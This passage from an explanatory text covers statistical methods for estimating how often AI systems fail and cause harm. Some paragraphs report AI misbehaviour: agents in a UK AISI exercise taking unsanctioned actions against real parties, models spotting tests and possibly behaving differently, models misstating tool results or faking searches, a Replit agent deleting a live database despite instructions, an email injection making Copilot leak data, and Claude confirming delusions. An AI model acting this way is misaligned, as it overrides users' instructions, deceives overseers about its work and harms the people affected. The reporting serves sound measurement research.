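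Even careful applications of the formula may have to assume that error rates measured on one kind of data hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a hand-labelled set, the classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false positive rate was about 3%, enough to produce about 2,100 flags even if none of the 65,704 pairs were similar. The researchers accounted for the uncertainty in these rates by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with resampled data. But their labelled set had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so they assumed the same error rates for those pairs and described the assumption as plausible but untested.

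### Checking by hand

If reviewers read the flagged conversations, they don't need to assume a specificity. In the worked example, they would read all 1,400 and find that 400 are dangerous. Their review removes the false positives from the count, leaving only the missed cases to estimate.

The 100 missed cases are hard to find among 998,600 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average. Many classifiers also give each conversation a risk score, so reviewers can divide the unflagged conversations into groups by score and check a larger share of the high-scoring group. This is *stratified sampling*. Suppose that 80 of the 100 missed cases are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores:

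| Group | Conversations | Checked | Dangerous ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 1,400 | 400 | 400 |
| Unflagged, high score | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 80 |
| Unflagged, low score | 988,600 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 480, close to the true 500. But the count of 8 could easily have been 3 or 14 by chance, and finding none in 5,000 is consistent with almost 600 cases in the last group. Allowing for both uncertainties, the prevalence lies between about 0.04% and 0.11%. Reviewers supplied 7,400 labels to get this range. Measuring the specificity on 100,000 harmless conversations gave an only slightly narrower range, even though that calculation treated the sensitivity as known.

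Pinterest uses a more flexible version. Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance of selection that rises with its views and its risk score, then weight each selected item by the reciprocal of that chance so that risky items do not dominate the estimate. For the same number of labels, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In one simulation, favouring risky items too strongly made the range almost three times as wide, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection received very large weights.

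They also choose the items for human checking this way. A classifier may make more mistakes on widely seen content, and test examples chosen for convenience would not reveal this.

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, combines a small set of human labels with a large set of model labels. In the version that Fiedler tested,

estimate = human rate in sample + w × (model rate overall − model rate in sample)

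where the weight w depends on how useful the model's labels are. Suppose people find a failure in 8% of a random sample of 2,000 conversations. The model flags 13% of the same sample but only 12% of all conversations, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many failures. With w = 1, the estimate is 8 + (12 − 13) = 7%. If the model's labels are useless, w falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In Fiedler's simulations this method remained reliable with poor judges, while the standard correction with shared error rates often did not. It still needs enough human-labelled cases, though, and at a prevalence of 0.05% a random sample of 2,000 would contain only one.

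All these methods treat the human labels as correct. But a reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless conversation in 1,000 as dangerous has the same specificity as the classifier in the example, and would produce about five false cases when checking 5,000 unflagged conversations. In the table above, each false case would add nearly 200 to the estimated total. A second and third reviewer should therefore check every case the first one finds. Dobi and colleagues report that a majority vote of three people scored about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms.

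Human disagreement also limits what we can learn from Mengesha and colleagues' check of the language model they used to search incident databases. They drew a random sample of entries that the model had accepted, partly accepted or rejected, and asked people to label them without seeing its answers. Four people labelled entries for the question about chatbots and self-harm, and three labelled entries for a question about injuries and damage involving self-driving cars. On both questions, the model's labels agreed with the humans' labels more than the humans' labels agreed with each other (0.69 versus 0.56 for self-driving cars).

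The model's agreement with the humans was 0.51 when the only question was whether a self-driving entry described the right kind of event, compared with 0.80 among the humans. One person's labels for the chatbot question matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspect that this person may have seen its answers. Excluding that comparison lowers the model's average agreement for chatbots from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the human average of 0.68. The researchers also tested only one model, in a single run.

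An agreement score cannot go into the correction formula, because it combines missed cases and false positives in one number. False positives could matter a great deal here because, at a specificity of 99%, the model would wrongly accept five of every 500 unrelated entries, and it accepted only 14 entries for the chatbot question across both years. The researchers inspected those 14 themselves. To find out how many real cases the model missed, someone would have to read a much larger sample of the entries it rejected.

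## Predicting failure rates in use from test results

A developer can count failures in real conversations only after people start using the system, and outsiders usually can't see those conversations. Often the only failure rate available comes from a test. Multiplying that rate by the number of users or responses can give a result that is wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### Why test rates don't carry over

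Developers often test models with prompts chosen because they are likely to cause failures. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, for example, consist of real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports both GPT-5.4 Thinking's test scores and the failure rates later measured in ChatGPT. The model produced disallowed violent content in 16.9% of test responses but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 responses to users, so the test rate was about 1,200 times the rate in use. For sexual content, it was about 60 times the rate in use.

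Failure rates in tests and in use differ partly because their denominators differ. Every prompt in the violence test invites violent content, while most users ask about something else. To predict the number of failures in use, we would have to multiply the test rate by the number of equally provocative user requests, which nobody has counted.

The ChatGPT figures suggest that the 60% failure rate in Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm estimate, which came from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, is too high. About 5.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5 Thinking, released in August 2025, gave unsafe help with self-harm. OpenAI estimates that 50 in every 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which implies a failure rate of about 11%. The comparison is rough because the 60% describes earlier models and also counts replies that merely failed to discourage self-harm.

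Test conditions can also differ from ordinary use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution.

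Ten in 122 is about 8%, but that figure can't be taken as the rate across all tasks given to AI agents. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is outside testing. The 8% is also a poor summary of the test, because one model accounted for nine of the ten runs, in 43 attempts. Another model accounted for the tenth, in 35 attempts, and the other five had none in 44 attempts between them. The runs weren't independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

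Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This doesn't prove that a model behaves better when it spots a test, but if it does, the failure rate in tests will be too low. Hard prompts have the opposite effect, so an estimator may not know whether to raise or lower the rate.

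### Replaying real conversations through a new model

Deployment Simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues propose, replaces the hard prompts with a random sample of ordinary ones. It has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from those that users had with the current model. Cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
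4. Fix the instructions for a model judge that looks for each kind of misbehaviour, and calculate how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The forecast is a rate per response in ordinary use, so it can be multiplied directly by the number of responses. The same judge is used for both the forecast and the result, so a close match shows that the simulation was realistic but doesn't show whether the judge was right.

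The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to false claims about having used a tool. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates may not hold for all of ChatGPT.

They made forecasts for three models. The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective, but they made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day.

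OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports good headline results. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the logarithms of the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of category and model.

However, much of this accuracy comes from some failures always being common and others always being rare. Assuming that each type of failure would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in its predecessor, GPT-5.2, would have worked about as well. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the GPT-5.2 rates, and the median error is about 1.5× for both.

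The researchers' own test gave the same answer. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures, and the simulation did no better overall than the previous rates (p = 0.66). It did better in 11 of the 20 categories. This kind of score depends heavily on a few common failures:

| Failures per 100,000 responses | Previous model | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
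| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts the model had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple, which the previous rate could not have shown. But its errors on the other two behaviours outweighed that advantage.

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Over a billion responses, the forecast would give 17,000 cases and the observed rate 352,000, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They checked this by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any mismatch with the real rates had to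 come from the environment. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×.

The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The researchers could compare it with the Challenging Prompts tests in nine categories. The real rate changed by at least 1.5× in only 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the tests in 7 (54%). Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremist content, for which every model scored 0.0%, so the tests couldn't predict any change. Without those three cases, the tests were right in 7 of 10. Nobody can know before release which rates will change by 1.5×, so the results for all 27 cases also matter. The simulation was right in 20 of these and the tests in 16.

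### Converting a test score into a real rate

To predict actual rates from the tests, Williams and colleagues had to convert one into the other. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

This is the same as

rate in use = e^β × (test failure rate)^α

If α is 1, e^β is an ordinary conversion factor, and doubling the test rate doubles the prediction. If α is 0.4, doubling the test rate raises the prediction by only about a third. The fitted lines then gave these predictions for GPT-5.4, with all rates except the test rate per 100,000 responses:

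| Category | Test failure rate | Predicted from test | Simulation | Previous model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
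| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

In seven of the nine categories, the rate predicted from the test was within about 2× of the real rate, although the test rates were 60 to 1,200 times too high. So a hard test can give a reasonable estimate of the real rate if somebody has measured both rates for earlier versions of the system.

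The conversion failed in the two categories where GPT-5.4 had a test rate of zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers added half a failure to each count. For non-violent wrongdoing, this gave a prediction of 0.7 when the observed rate was 11.4, which is too low by a factor of about 16. For extremism, the earlier models had also scored zero, so there were no test failures to fit the line to, and the prediction was too low by a factor of more than 30.

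Even where the predictions look good, the fit is fragile because it estimates two unknowns from only three points. For sexual content, refitting the line to the published rates gives an α of about −1, which implausibly implies that models that fail the test more often fail less often in use. The prediction for this category was about half the observed rate. The α for violent wrongdoing is also negative. In both categories, the test rate and the real rate had moved in opposite directions between the earlier models, perhaps by chance.

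The simulation came closer than the converted test score in six of the nine categories. Its advantage in the overall score was just significant (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in the converted scores after seeing the outcome, and they say the result should not count as confirmation. With the forecasts they registered before the release, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

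Few people outside OpenAI could calculate such a factor, since it requires earlier models' failure rates in actual use. An estimator could apply OpenAI's factor to another company's chatbot, but the differences between categories suggest that the result would be unreliable. The estimator would also have to run the same test, because the factor would be different for a harder set of prompts.

### Trying the method with public conversations

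Outsiders can use public conversations instead of private ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Contributors let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new last response to each conversation, then compared the failure rates with those in private ChatGPT data.

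Predictions from the public conversations in WildChat were less reliable but still useful. About 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. Williams and colleagues compared the two sources on three of the models and found an average error of 2.4× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent private conversations. When WildChat was used to predict which of two models would fail less often, the prediction was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

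The predictions were much worse for *agentic* behaviour, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including calculator hacking and false claims about completed work, and report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are agentic. They may have averaged the two figures differently, so the 37 is probably best treated as a sign that some predictions failed badly.

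WildChat's limitations here are unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People now give AI systems long tasks that hardly existed when volunteers contributed these chats. The agentic failures are also among the hardest for an outsider to judge, because telling a lie from a mistake may require seeing the model's private reasoning.

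Better simulation of tools might help. In a separate experiment on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. When this model had access to the original session and the code, a second model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. An outsider would need similar records to repeat this, and WildChat doesn't contain them.

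### When a test finds no failures

A test of any realistic size will miss the rarest failures. A test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero.

Suppose each response has a probability p of being a failure. The probability that n independent responses contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. We look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

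(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ n, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For a system that gives a billion responses, a clean test leaves room for this many failures:

| Responses tested, none failing | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit per billion responses |
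|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000003% | 3 |

A developer who tests 1,000 responses and finds nothing wrong therefore cannot rule out three million failures. Three million is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. It would be a mistake to enter either number into a calculation of total harm as a known count.

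The rule assumes that the test responses resemble those in use and that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. Finding no failures on ordinary questions also shows little about how often the system fails when people deliberately try to misuse it.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter version when they searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. A reader can easily overlook a single odd response, so they assumed their search would find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for as many as ten new kinds. These assumptions raised the limit from about 0.0004% to about 0.003%. Their search found nothing new, but any one new kind could still occur up to 29,000 times per billion responses.

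### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that each response passed, but some responses come closer to failing than others. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. A test that asks each question once would probably miss the dangerous answer, but asking it many times can reveal it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the share of bad answers to a question its *elicitation probability*. For some behaviours, they could calculate this probability directly from the model.

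Their method, developed at Anthropic and two other institutions, estimates how high this probability gets among the riskiest questions. Let Q(n) be the level that only one question in n exceeds. A set of 1,000 test questions gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but at a million questions the risk depends on Q(1,000,000), which the test is too small to show. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values tend to follow a regular pattern:

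−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same number. The pattern comes from a branch of statistics about extreme values, such as the highest flood in a century. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend the line.

In an invented example, one test question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold step multiplies the value by 0.75:

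| One question in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

No question in the test was likely to produce a dangerous answer, but the riskiest of a million questions would produce one about one time in 20. If the first measurement had been 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast in the last row would be about 2.5%, so a small change in the measurements can halve the forecast.

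Jones and colleagues tested the method by forecasting from 100 to 1,000 questions and checking the results against sets of up to 90,000. Many of the questions asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. Their forecasts of the riskiest question's elicitation probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they predicted from 900 questions to 90,000. The average error across all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50×, because some forecasts were very wrong. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions.

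These errors are large, but the method gives an estimate where an ordinary test gives only an upper limit. It makes two demanding assumptions, that the test questions come from the same mix as the questions in use and that the test is large enough for its ten riskiest questions to show the pattern. In these experiments, another language model wrote both sets of questions, so they came from the same source, but real attackers change their questions when one fails. The researchers checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the pattern to continue, but extrapolating from 1,000 questions to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude.

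Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the riskiest question will be, the share of questions above a chosen risk, and the chance of at least one bad answer, but they don't directly forecast the total number of failures. The expected total is the sum of the elicitation probabilities of all the questions asked in use, including the many with a small risk as well as the few with a large one.

### Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

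Journalists took none of these precautions when they applied the roughly 9% error rate from Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews to trillions of searches. TechSpot, for example, estimated 57 million wrong answers an hour.

Google objects that the test does not reflect what people actually search for, and the way its questions were chosen supports this objection. They come from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark that *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes as "adversarially collected against GPT-4 responses". According to The Decoder, each question had made at least one AI model fail in a preliminary round. The 9% is therefore a failure rate on hard questions, and nobody has published a factor for converting it into a rate for ordinary searches.

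Google also said that the benchmark contains mistakes, which could make some correct Overviews look wrong. Google's internal tests don't establish how often Overviews are wrong. In those tests, the underlying model, Gemini 3, gave false information 28% of the time, but Sims notes in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that the model didn't have access to Google Search. Google says Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

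The other doubtful factor is how often an Overview appears. Oumi's test could not measure this, because Oumi repeated a search several times if the first produced no Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches from the United States in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. If that share held for all 5 trillion searches, an error rate of 9% would give about 62 billion wrong Overviews a year, or 7 million an hour, which is about an eighth of TechSpot's figure.

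That estimate isn't reliable either, because it is based on trending searches, about half of which concerned sport. Questions produced an Overview 65% of the time and other searches only 9.5%, so the true share depends on how many searches are questions. Oumi's error rate also came entirely from questions. An estimator should use separate error rates for questions and other searches, but nobody has measured the rate for other searches.

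Xu and colleagues did examine Overviews from more ordinary searches. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages that the Overview cited. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims. This rate is not directly comparable with the 9% error rate because the two have different denominators. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average, so there was roughly one contradicted claim for every three Overviews. Some of those claims may be true, since a cited page can be wrong, and many may be irrelevant to what the user wanted to know. To find the share of Overviews that give users a wrong answer, someone would have to check a random sample from real searches, and only Google has the records to draw one.

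## Moving from failures to harm, and where proxies mislead

Even with an exact count of wrong answers, estimating how many people they hurt requires the last factor in the rate-based formula, the probability that a failure causes harm. This is often the hardest factor to measure because the record of a failure usually ends with the system's answer, and any harm happens later and elsewhere.

### From a bad answer to an injury

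Bad advice injures someone only if it reaches a person, the person acts on it, and the action does damage. The factor therefore splits into three shares:

probability of harm given failure = r × a × d

- r is the share of failures that reach somebody who could act on them.
- a is the share of those people who do act.
- d is the share of those actions that injure someone.

The hypothetical chatbot in the first section gives 20,000 dangerous answers a year, and one in 100 injures someone, which makes 200 injuries. That rate could happen if 80% of the answers reach a reader who could act on them, 25% of those readers follow the advice, and 5% of those who follow it get hurt, since 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.01. As in the Valley fever chain, each share counts only the cases that passed the step before. If only 5% of those readers follow the advice, and the other shares stay the same, there are 40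 injuries.

The split helps because different evidence is relevant to each share. A developer's logs can show whether a user opened an answer, researchers can survey people about what they did next, and hospital records may show who was injured.

The share of failures that people act on, and the share of those that cause harm, also vary between kinds of failure. Hardly anyone acts on a wrong opening year for a museum, and those who do come to no harm. Suppose a system makes a million errors, of which 1% are dangerous and the rest trivial. If one dangerous error in 100 causes an injury, there are 100 injuries, but applying the same factor to all million errors would give 10,000. An estimator should therefore use a separate factor for each kind of failure. The total will still be gross harm, because it doesn't subtract the harm avoided where the system replaces a more error-prone person.

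A person can suffer when somebody alters their photograph with Grok, even if they never read or act on its output. A software agent that can run commands can also cause harm without a person acting on its mistakes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI agents, describes a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing.

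Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for such systems:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability of harm given failure × average loss when harm occurs

If every failure that the system carries out does harm, so that d is 1, the middle factor provably equals the share of failed outputs that the system carries out, which a company can count. But an agent that deletes a spare copy of a file has carried out a failure without hurting anyone. Where such harmless failures are common, the share of failures carried out is only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

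Srivastava and Sah's main example shows how little a single disaster reveals about the factors. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm, and deduce that the software had a 98% chance of failing. If the firm could have lost up to $1 billion, the same calculation gives 49%. They also calculate that better oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83%, but that figure depends on their assumption that oversight would have lowered the chance of harm to 15%.

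### How a proxy comes apart from harm

Someone who can't measure these shares usually relies on a proxy, such as the number of failures, and assumes harm rises and falls with it.

Some proxies never tracked the harm. The total number of wrong AI Overviews is probably one of these, because the few errors that could injure someone might become more common while the total falls.

In other cases the relation between the proxy and harm changes. For example, if ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users improved, harm could fall even while the share of such users stayed the same.

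A proxy can also fail because people try to raise their scores on it. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Suppose a test of chatbots gives full marks to any reply about suicide that includes a helpline number. A developer could raise its chatbot's score by training it to add the number to every such reply, without making the rest of the reply safer.

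This can happen even when nobody is gaming the measure. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. It first gave patients a drug, then included only those whose extra beats the drug had suppressed in the randomized comparison, so the treatment had already worked as judged by the proxy.

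Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), so the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

The extra beats predicted deaths among untreated patients. But suppressing them did not remove the cause of those deaths, and the drugs could apparently trigger fatal heart rhythms. An estimate of lives saved based on the number of beats suppressed would have shown a benefit when the drugs were doing harm. No multiplier could have corrected that estimate, because it had the wrong sign.

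Similarly, a developer might halve the number of dangerous replies from a chatbot by making it refuse more questions. Harm would not necessarily halve too, because some of the people the chatbot turned away might get worse advice elsewhere.

### Inferring severe harm from minor events

Safety engineers have long hoped to predict rare disasters from common mishaps. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody, a ratio known as the *accident triangle*. If the ratio were fixed, 3,000 harmless accidents would imply about ten major injuries, and an estimator could use the same method to estimate severe harms from a count of harmless AI failures.

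Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the records behind them have never been found. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents at 297 companies and found about 10 minor injuries for each serious one, where Heinrich had reported 29. Different definitions of "serious" and "minor" may explain some of the gap, and if they do, a ratio cannot be reused without its definitions.

Minor injuries can also become less common without a matching fall in deaths. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, injuries and illnesses recorded by private employers fell from 3.5 per 100 full-time workers in 2010 to 2.7 in 2022, while deaths rose from 3.6 to 3.7 per 100,000 workers. There were roughly 970 recorded injuries and illnesses per death in 2010 and 730 in 2022. Applying the 2010 ratio to the 2022 injury rate would have predicted a death rate of 2.8, about a quarter too low. These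 ratios are rough because the death rate also covers public employees and the self-employed, and employers may have become less diligent about recording minor injuries.

One reason for the difference is that many minor injuries come from hazards that almost never kill. Preventing paper cuts in an office, for example, lowers the injury count without saving any lives.

A weaker version of the idea has some support. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites over 13 years and found that sites with a larger number of minor injuries were more likely to have a fatal one. Minor events may therefore help rank sites that do similar work by fatal risk, even if they can't predict the number of deaths.

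### How records enter a registry

With AI incidents, the ratio of harmful to harmless events also depends on who reports them. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of events involving AI agents, disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, and noted whether each had affected a real person or organisation:

| How the event came to light | Records | Harm realised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
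| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability that its finder disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

None of these shares is the probability that a failure causes harm. The first two are almost certainly too high, because few people report agent mistakes that hurt nobody. The next two are low because researchers generally try to reveal flaws before they hurt anyone. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

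The overall 38% depends on how many of the cases are flaws disclosed by researchers. If researchers had disclosed twice as many, with the same small share causing harm, the figure would have fallen to about 24% without any change in how dangerous agents are. Kumar and colleagues say their counts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they classified it.

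The mix of sources can also create misleading patterns. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. Differences in sources could explain much of this roughly sevenfold gap, since 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers, compared with 26 of the 59 records for autonomous systems. In the full catalogue, when Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous systems. Some of the groups behind the adjustment are tiny, so autonomy may still matter, but we can't tell how much from the registry.

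### Signs of harm in conversations

Conversation logs can contain evidence of harm as well as failures, because users sometimes describe what happened after they took a chatbot's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as a user ending up with false beliefs, making judgements that do not reflect their own values, or acting against those values.

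Sharma and colleagues' main results are about the potential for disempowerment. About 0.076% of conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. They calculate that this would be about 76,000 conversations a day, assuming a total of 100 million a day. This is a count of risky conversations, and many of the users may have ignored what they read or already believed it.

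The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed or regretted sending a message it had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They checked every conversation with moderate or severe potential, a much larger group than the 0.076% with severe potential, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

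Data from Sharma and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often conversations with the potential for disempowerment showed signs of it. From 1.5 million conversations, they grouped 7,200 with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs and 13,172 with the same potential to distort actions. If the groups included every such conversation, about 10% of the first and 2% of the second showed signs of real disempowerment. If the grouping left some out, the true shares would be lower.

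Even these shares are closer to a, the share of people who act, than to the full probability of harm. Some users described lost money or damaged relationships, but others only said that Claude had opened their eyes. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could make them too high. If the language model wrongly flagged signs of real distortion in one in ten of the 7,200 conversations, those errors alone could account for the whole 10%. More than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" that should have been "moderate" counts as a match.

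User ratings can be a misleading proxy for harm. Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate set of rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often include regret.

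Ratings therefore miss the users who don't know that they have been misled. Training on ratings could also be dangerous, because a chatbot that learned to please users might learn to confirm their delusions. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this concern with a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training. When they used it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the share of such answers barely changed. The preference model was less biased than the raw ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

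### Harms that benchmarks leave out

An estimate that starts from a benchmark can count only harms that begin with the kind of failure the benchmark tests. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, give an idea of how much that might exclude. They collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have, and assigned each one a main failure:

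| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Most safety benchmarks score a model's replies, so they are most relevant to the 15%. Some also test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which would cover part of the misuse. They are unlikely to cover a case like the one at a school near Baltimore in 2025, where a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed a student. A benchmark could measure how often the detector makes that mistake, but the harm came largely from sending armed police before anyone had checked the alert.

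A benchmark that scores one reply at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly. In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a persona on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that a relationship like this can become dangerous without any single message breaking a rule.

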